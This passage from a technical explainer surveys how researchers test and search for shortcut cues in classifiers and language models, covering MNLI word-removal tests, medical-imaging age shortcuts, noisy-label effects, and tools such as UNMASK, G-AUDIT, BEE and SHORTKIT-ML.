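One open model, OLMo 3 32B, fell from 90.8% to 73.3% on MNLI, so R is 100 · (73.3 − 33.3) / (90.8 − 33.3), or about 70%. Among all the models that answered directly, without reasoning first, R ranged from 36% to 72% on MNLI. It was only 14% to 29% on ANLI, which uses sentences people wrote to fool strong models.

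MNLI is old and widely available, so language models might have memorised it during earlier training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo version for the text of both datasets. They made 80 comparisons between items whose first sentence they found there and the remaining items. Only seven showed a reliable difference, compared with about four expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions.

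For a stronger test, the researchers made 368 new items that no model could have memorised. The first sentences came from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote the second sentences for most items, either in the style of MNLI or under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. Volunteers labelled the items without knowing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which everyone agreed with the intended label. This left 168 items in MNLI style, 148 without the cues and 52 pairs taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

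| Words left in the sentences | R, MNLI style | R, without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| All except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When the nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the items without the cues. When only nouns and verbs were left, so that words like "not" were gone, the reverse was true in all seven models tested. The cues can explain both results, but memorisation can't. With complete sentences, the models scored 93% to 98% on the items without the cues, so they didn't need the cues to do the task.

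Most of the new items had only one human label, none of the volunteers was a native speaker of English, and the sentences without the cues were longer, so the two styles differ in more than the cues. Some models also showed a small difference, such as 53% against 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro without nouns. The agreement between models is stronger evidence than any single figure.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, so it did not show the large gap between the two. But it also retained more on the MNLI-style items than on those without the cues. Its test covered only 400 items from each of the older datasets, and other reasoning models may behave differently.

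Removing words can also make a model favour one answer regardless of the item. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate each answer's average score over all items, subtract it from that answer's score on each item, and choose the highest result. If "neutral" scores 2.0 and "contradiction" 1.5 on one item, but their averages are 2.2 and 0.9, the corrected scores are −0.2 and 0.6, so the answer changes from "neutral" to "contradiction". The correction raises DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22% to 49%, so about a third of its apparent loss came from this bias.

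Subtracting the average score can hide the effect that a conflict test should measure. If every review carries the name "Anna Keller", the name may raise the score of "positive" by about the same amount each time, and the subtraction would remove that increase. Using equal numbers of reviews with each name prevents this. Rubio and colleagues' detection costs have the opposite weakness because they keep the threshold fixed. If added silence moves all the scores in one direction, the cost can rise even if the detector still ranks the recordings correctly.

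Good performance on partial inputs doesn't always come from a shortcut. BioASQ pairs medical questions with passages from research papers that help answer them. Without the passages, five language models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on its yes/no questions, most likely because they had already learned the answers. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer.

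Poor performance on a partial-input test, which gives a model only part of each example, doesn't rule out a shortcut. The number of words that two sentences share is a cue in MNLI, but a model that receives only one of the sentences can't use it. The test also can't establish that a model relies on the words in that part when it has the whole input.

### When the cue may be legitimate evidence

Age can help diagnose many illnesses, so developers may not want a medical model to ignore it. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) test whether a model becomes less fair as it encodes more information about age. They call the use of age a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

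One test used networks trained to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays, with a second output that predicts the patient's age. Multiplying the training signal from the age output by a positive number makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative number makes it encode age less strongly. The test covered 25 settings, with five networks trained at each.

For each network, they used a linear model to predict age from the network's features. A smaller error meant that the features contained more information about age. They also estimated how quickly the network's rates of correct and false alarms change with a patient's age. If s is the average size of these changes, performance differs by a factor of about e^(10s) between patients ten years apart in age, so an s of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about 10.5%.

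The researchers repeated the experiment after removing some patients to strengthen or eliminate the relation between age and the illness. A negative correlation in the table means that networks with more information about age were less fair:

| Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Stronger relation with age | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Relation removed | 0.12 | 0.22 |

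Measuring only the amount of age information would not have revealed the problem. Among networks that predicted age with similar error (8.5 to 9.5 years), performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of age after training on the data with the stronger relation, but by 1.6% after training on the data with no relation.

Brown and colleagues also tested a model that diagnoses skin conditions. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it was worse at recognising acne in older patients. But the correlation between age information and unfairness was not significant, so they conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. The evidence for this is weak because the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

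The method requires many training runs and the age of every patient. It can test whether a shortcut is present but can't measure how much harm it does. Its results may also be misleading if some age groups are too small to measure fairness reliably.

### Why a better held-out score can mean worse performance elsewhere

For many models and datasets, the models that score higher on held-out data also do better on new kinds of data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which the pattern reverses and higher-scoring models do worse on new kinds of data.

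In one study, researchers trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world correlated with the type of object to be recognised. With correct labels, models that were more accurate on data like the training set were also more accurate on data without the correlation. This relation reversed when the researchers randomly corrupted many of the training labels and the models fitted all of them. It was still positive, though less clear, when the models did not fit some of the wrong labels. On coloured digits, the relation was positive at 15% label noise and negative at 20%.

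A model can't use the task signal to fit wrong labels, so it has to fit them using features unrelated to the task. More data can make this worse because it contains more wrong labels. In a simulation with 300 features, only one of them relevant, and a fifth of the labels wrong, a larger training set raised accuracy on similar data and lowered it on shifted data.

A theorem in *Accuracy on the wrong line* gives a minimum for the damage in a linear model. If the new data differ only in the irrelevant features, an example that the model classified correctly as positive becomes wrong with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

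Γ = n · (τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

Here n is the number of irrelevant features the model uses, and their weights are between τ and M in size. γ is how strongly the average change in these features pushes the score in the wrong direction, σ measures how much the change varies, and C is the highest score of any example before the change. Suppose all the weights are 0.1, γ and σ are 1, and C is 2.5. The probability of an error is then at least 34% with 30 irrelevant features and at least 99.8% with 50.

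The theorem applies only if the change works against the model's weights and the scores aren't too large, so it does not predict that noisy labels always reverse the relation. In experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, a misleading correlation also did not reverse the relation by itself when the labels were correct. But when every example carries the cue, the relation can reverse even without wrong labels. For example, a film-review model that uses only the names does better on matched reviews than one that uses only the text, but worse on clean reviews.

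Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data, for example from the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and finds that they fail on datasets where categories correlate strongly with an irrelevant attribute. In a follow-up test on groups of pictures without such a strong correlation, the predicted and actual rankings agreed fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. These methods are therefore least dependable where developers most need to know whether a model relies on a cue.

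## Can a cue be found when nobody knows what it is?

Developers who suspect that a model relies on reviewers' names can delete or swap the names. If they don't know which cue the model might be using, they first have to find a candidate, and the training data alone can't identify one. When the names and the text both predict every label, nothing in the data shows that the model shouldn't use the names. The search therefore needs other information, such as a list of recorded attributes, the model's mistakes or a person's judgement. Most methods produce candidates that somebody still has to check.

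### Auditing the data before training

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed for medical datasets. An attribute can become a shortcut only if it helps predict the label (utility) and a model can infer it from the input (detectability). A reviewer's age might predict the label, but a model can't use it if nothing in the review reveals it. In Zech and colleagues' data, the hospital an X-ray came from met both conditions, since networks recognised it almost perfectly and pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the others.

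In a set of medical images, G-AUDIT found the highest risk in image height, image width and year of collection. In health records used to study stigmatising language by doctors, clinical specialty carried the highest risk, ahead of patients' sex and race for several tasks.

An image's original height and width can reveal where it came from, even after resizing. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) used skin images from two sources, one with images of 600 by 450 pixels and the other 1,024 by 1,024. They resized every image to 224 by 224, but networks could still identify the source with 99% accuracy.

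An audit like this can rank only attributes that somebody has recorded. Cancer clinics, for example, often put a ruler next to a tumour to track its growth. If the dataset has no record of which photographs contain a ruler, the ruler can't appear in the ranking.

### When a simple model fits too well

Another warning sign, which requires no list of attributes, is a very simple model fitting the labels of a difficult task almost perfectly. Something simple in the input must then predict those labels.

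Memorisation can't explain the fit if the model is small enough. Suppose we take N pictures with d pixel values each and give every picture one of two labels at random. If the pictures have no special arrangement, the probability that a linear model can fit all the labels is

P = 2^(1 − N) · [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 pixel values, so the probability is exactly one half for 6,146 pictures. For the 10,000 training pictures in two of its categories, it is practically zero. A linear model that fits all of them has found a real pattern.

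The pattern may be what the model is supposed to learn, so developers need to know roughly how hard the task is. A linear model classifies only about half of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but it perfectly classified four of the five kinds of noise that Yu and colleagues tested. A score near 100% on images like CIFAR-10's would therefore be a strong warning. The same score would mean little if the task were to tell daytime photographs from nighttime ones.

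A low score doesn't rule out a cue, though. A linear model did worse on autoregressive noise than on clean pictures, although a small convolutional network could separate that noise. Rare cues also hardly affect the score. If perfectly reliable names appear on 1% of film reviews, the best attainable accuracy rises only from 80% to 80.2%. Even a correct warning doesn't show what the cue is. Losses early in training can sometimes narrow the search to particular examples, but only if other examples lack the cue.

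### Proposing and testing patterns in text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for suspects and the test of whether a classifier uses them. They start with 5,000 labelled training examples and proceed as follows:

1. A language model reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but aren't necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any input.
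2. A second language model checks whether the code does what its description promises, and the first one repairs it if necessary. The pipeline also merges duplicates.
3. The code runs on all the examples. A pattern survives if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, after a correction for the number of patterns tested.
4. The researchers look at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, and check whether the trained classifier chooses the associated label unusually often.
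5. A language model rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the right answer stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by enough, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.

For instance, "The museum never closed" and "The museum is still open" both contradict "The museum closed in 1990". If replacing the first sentence with the second lowers the probability a classifier assigns to contradiction, the classifier was relying partly on "never".

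On MNLI's sentence pairs, the search narrowed 625 proposals to the ten highest-ranked patterns. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, used six. The table shows four of the ten. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, and the last column gives the average change in probability, in percentage points, after the rewriting.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Models that use it | Change |
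|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | Both | −15.0 |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | Both | −7.9 |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.4 | BERT only | −6.8 |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | Neither | −7.4 |

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The claim is true in general, but this row is weak evidence for it. The average change was nearly as large as for ordinary negation, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm an effect.

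Film reviews served as a check on false alarms. The search found ten words or groups of words for each of two review collections, such as "superb" for positive reviews. Five of these patterns in one collection and eight in the other were common enough to test. BERT didn't depend on any of these particular patterns, and the average change was below one point. It may still use them, though, because the rewriting has to preserve the opinion. If "superb" is replaced with another word of praise, a model that understands both will give the same answer.

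On a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, both models used all ten patterns. Six of the patterns were mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation, and they covered all but two of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, missing "male" and "female". A simpler search for individual words that correlate with toxicity had found only insults.

But UNMASK also listed insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing them had the largest effect, about 67 points for BERT. An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so although the causal test can show that a model uses a pattern, a person still has to decide whether it should. The rewriting can also change the right answer, though in a check of 100 accepted examples, 94 kept it. Rewriting usually removes several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each one.

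### Looking for concepts inside a network

UNMASK can't find a cue that nobody can express as a short line of code, which rules out most cues in pictures. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, search a network's activations instead. They cut pictures that the network assigns to a category into patches, pass the patches through the network and collect the activations in a matrix A. They then approximate it with two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

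A ≈ U · Wᵀ

Each column of W is a "concept", a direction in activation space, and the entries of U measure how strongly each concept is present in each patch. One concept might correspond to feathers and another to waves.

To find the suspicious ones, the researchers use the network's mistakes. Suppose it fails to recognise a waterbird on land. The bird is in the picture, so the missing evidence is probably the water. They leave the weights alone and change the activations a by one step towards the right answer:

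a′ = a − step size · (gradient of the loss with respect to a)

If the step switches the wave concept on, water would have helped the network recognise the bird. On a landbird that the network mistook for a waterbird, the same kind of step should switch waves off. To score a concept, the researchers take the share of missed examples in which the step switches it on and subtract the share in which the step switches it off. They do the reverse for false alarms, then average the two results. If the results for waves are 70% and 60%, the score is 0.65. The researchers treat any concept that scores above 0.55 as a suspected shortcut.

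In the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, the suspected concepts were mostly vegetation and open water. Removing them from the activations raised accuracy in the worst group from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it slightly. For blond hair in celebrity photographs, the gain was about ten points, although the suspected concepts, such as hair length, lips and eye make-up, correlated only weakly with gender, the known cue. Gender is spread over the whole face, so a method based on small patches finds individual features of it.

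Coloured digits allow a check on false alarms and missed cues. In networks trained without a link between colour and digit, an average of 1.4 to 2.1 of up to 80 concepts still passed the threshold. None scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have excluded them. When each of the ten digits had its own colour in training, only 2.7 to 5.7 concepts passed. No run flagged a concept for the digit nine, which was grey. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the networks treated grey as the default, so there was little to detect.

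The method needs the model to make mistakes on held-out data. When the held-out digits had the same colour link as the training data, informative mistakes were rarer and the scores were less reliable. If the cue is perfectly reliable in the held-out data, a model that follows it makes no mistakes, and the score can't be calculated.

BEE, a tool from bit-ml, avoids this requirement by examining what training does to a classifier's weights. It uses a pretrained network that represents pictures and words in the same space, so that a photograph of a horse lies near the word "horse". On top of this network it trains a linear classifier whose weights for each category start at the position of the category's name. If many horse pictures carry a watermark, training should pull the weights for "horse" towards "watermark". BEE compares the final weights with a pool of words, after removing those that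 define the category, and scores each word c for category k as

score(k, c) = similarity(k, c) − highest similarity of c to any other category

If "watermark" has a similarity of 0.30 to "horse" and its highest similarity to any other category is 0.12, its score is 0.18. The subtraction gives low scores to words that are close to every category. BEE then sorts the scores and cuts the list where the curve of sorted scores bends most sharply.

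This method works even if no watermark ever points to the wrong answer. That is an advantage, but the cue must have a name and the pretrained network must represent it. A faint pixel pattern or a reviewer's turn of phrase may meet neither condition. A sorted list also bends somewhere even when the data contain no cue, so the list itself is weak evidence. bit-ml recommends inserting the suspected cues into test pictures to see whether the answers change, which turns them into named cues that developers can test in the usual way.

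### Regions of a picture and moments in a recording

Sometimes developers know the attribute but not what reveals it. An X-ray model may rely on a patient's sex, for example, without anyone knowing which part of the image it uses. Achara and colleagues compare three networks: the one under audit, one that predicts sex, and a reference network trained for the same diagnosis on data where sex and diagnosis are unrelated. For each X-ray, they divide the image into a grid and rank the squares by their importance to each network. They then calculate how well the audited network's ranking agrees with the sex network's, after removing what the reference network explains:

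score = (r_as − r_ar · r_sr) / √[(1 − r_ar²)(1 − r_sr²)]

Each r is the correlation between two rankings, where a stands for the audited network, s for the sex network and r for the reference network. If the audited network's ranking correlates 0.6 with the sex network's and 0.5 with the reference network's, and the sex and reference networks' rankings correlate 0.4 with each other, the score is about 0.50. If the audited and sex networks' rankings correlated only 0.2, the score would be zero, because the reference network would account for all of that correlation.

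Achara and colleagues sort such maps individually into eight recurring patterns. Previous work averaged them over the whole dataset, which can hide a region that matters in only some pictures. In the chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns lay around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while the patterns for the diagnosis lay on the lungs.

The groups also help to locate errors: when the researchers ranked pictures by their group's error rate, the top fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors. Covering the suspected shortcut regions had mixed effects, and on some datasets it widened the gap between the best and worst subgroups. The maps are therefore more useful for suggesting where to look than for proving what the network uses.

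Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, look for cues using only the classifier's outputs. They silence the audio tenths of a second at a time to find the moments that most affect the classifier's answer, keep the top 10% and ask six audio-language models to describe what remains. They then use a language model to find descriptions that recur within one category but not in others. They accept a concept if descriptions from at least three of the six models lead to it.

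They tested this on five pairs of sounds that often occur together. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings with the second sound and one on recordings without it:

| Sound to recognise | Accompanying sound | Did the classifier rely on it? | Concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | Yes | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | Yes | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | Yes | "Speaking" |
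| Bird | Wind | Yes | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog | Clock | No evidence | None about clocks |

The researchers tested whether a classifier relied on the accompanying sound by running it on recordings with and without that sound, which gave them an independent answer to compare with the method's. The method named three of the four shortcuts. Its label for the fourth, "Continuous Sound", is too vague to identify the wind, though somebody who listened to the clips might recognise it.

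Agreement between the six models doesn't rule out mistakes. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, three models detected an "Explosion", which was probably the applause itself, and four detected a "Beep", apparently from music that the editing had cut off. A method that looks for important moments might also miss a cue that runs through the whole recording, such as the hum of a particular microphone.

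### What each method needs and returns

| Method | Needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| G-AUDIT | Labels and recorded attributes | Ranked attributes |
| Fitting a simple model | Labels and a sense of how hard the task is | A warning without a suspect |
| UNMASK | Labelled text and the model's probabilities | Patterns written as code |
| Gradient probes | Labelled mistakes and access to the network | Directions in the activations |
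| BEE | Labels, candidate words and a network that links pictures to words | Words for each category |
| Shortcut groups | A known attribute, balanced data and access to the network | Regions and groups of pictures |
| Audio concepts | Recordings and the model's outputs | Short descriptions |

None of these methods can replace all the others. A team that has bought access to a speech classifier over the internet can't inspect its activations, and a team with a unique collection of patient scans may have no balanced data for a reference network.

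### Where detectors agree and disagree

Some detectors raise an alarm whatever the data contain, so running several is not necessarily a safeguard. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) collected more than 20 methods in *SHORTKIT-ML* that look for a labelled attribute, such as sex or race, in a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it produces for its inputs. The researchers ask whether the embeddings still carry information about the attribute once the diagnosis is known.

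They tested 12 of the methods on artificial embeddings in which they had shifted a few of the numbers between two groups. The size of the shift is in standard deviations:

| Shift | Methods that raise an alarm | Alarm if at least seven must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 of 12 | No |
| 0.5 | 7 or 8 of 12 | Yes |
| 0.8 or more | 8 of 12 | Yes |

Three methods raised an alarm every time even when there was no shift. Requiring seven of the 12 methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but it also missed the weakest shift in every run. Four methods never raised an alarm at any shift strength, because they depend on a model's training or predictions, which the artificial data didn't have. That left eight methods that could raise an alarm, so the threshold required seven of those eight to agree.

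On real chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, six to eight of 13 methods detected the patient's sex, and six or seven detected age and race. Without the three methods that always raise an alarm, the counts drop to between three and five of ten. One of those ten, a frequency-based method, also raised an alarm on every dataset with no cue when embeddings had 512 numbers, and real embeddings are often longer. The evidence that race can be detected is therefore weaker than it would appear from a count of seven of 13.

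Linear probes detected sex in most of the networks but race in none, while a clustering method detected both. An audit that used only linear probes would therefore have missed race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that sex lies along a simple direction in the embeddings, while race is spread out less regularly. They also point out that finding an attribute in the embeddings doesn't show that the model relies on it.

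### When exceptions are few or missing

Many searches depend on examples in which the cue fails, which are rare when the cue is strong. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, examined this situation with SpRAy, which sorts relevance maps into clusters. In a simple demonstration, half of the pictures of the digit zero were red. The maps formed two clear clusters, one for pictures the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

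Delzer and Bender's main experiments were much harder. Most of the datasets had 800 training pictures, and the cue matched the label so often that each group of exceptions contained only eight pictures for SpRAy to find. They report that SpRAy struggled with such severe imbalance and with complex cues. Gender is a complex cue because a network may recognise it from the hair in one photograph and the chin in another, so the maps don't form one neat cluster.

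Several methods for repairing a model also depend on identifying which examples contain the cue, so if SpRAy sorts the examples wrongly, the repair starts from wrong information.

Artificial exceptions offer a way around the problem. A generative model changes a picture as little as possible until the classifier's answer changes, and a person then judges the result. If darkening a watermark in the corner switches the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" while the mouth stays the same, the watermark is a cue. The person doesn't have to suspect it beforehand. Adding such pictures to the training data with the right labels also weakens the correlation, and was the most consistently effective repair in the study. According to Delzer and Bender, earlier work had shown that this can help even when the original data contain no exceptions.

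The approach still depends on someone judging the pictures, and an expert who doesn't know what a diseased cell should look like can't tell whether the change was legitimate. The generative model must also be able to change the cue without changing the features relevant to the task, which may be hard if the two always occurred together in its training pictures.

### What a negative result establishes

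A search can fail to find a cue that is present in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first part of UNMASK on pairs of better and worse chatbot answers. One of the six subsets tests how precisely answers follow instructions, and in that subset none of the 95 candidate patterns was significantly associated with the better answer. They note that the subset may contain no superficial cue, or it may contain one that their code can't express.

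How reassuring a negative result should be depends on how often the method detects a cue that is there. Suppose developers think there is a 40% chance that their audio classifier relies on an unknown sound, and a search that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the search detects a share s of such shortcuts, the remaining probability is

0.4 · (1 − s) / [0.4 · (1 − s) + 0.6]

In the audio experiment, three of the four shortcuts were detected. At that rate of 75%, the probability falls to 14%. But four shortcuts are too few to establish the rate. The result is compatible with true rates from about 19% to 99%, and at 19% the probability falls only to 35%.

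Developers can get a better estimate for their own data by planting a cue. They can add a faint mark to some training examples, vary its coverage and reliability, train a model on each version and run the search on it. If the search misses a mark that demonstrably changes the model's answers, finding nothing in the original data means little. If it finds the mark down to a coverage of 1%, the developers have some reason to believe that no similar cue covers more than 1% of the original data. They still learn little about cues of a different kind, such as a writing style that no single word reveals.
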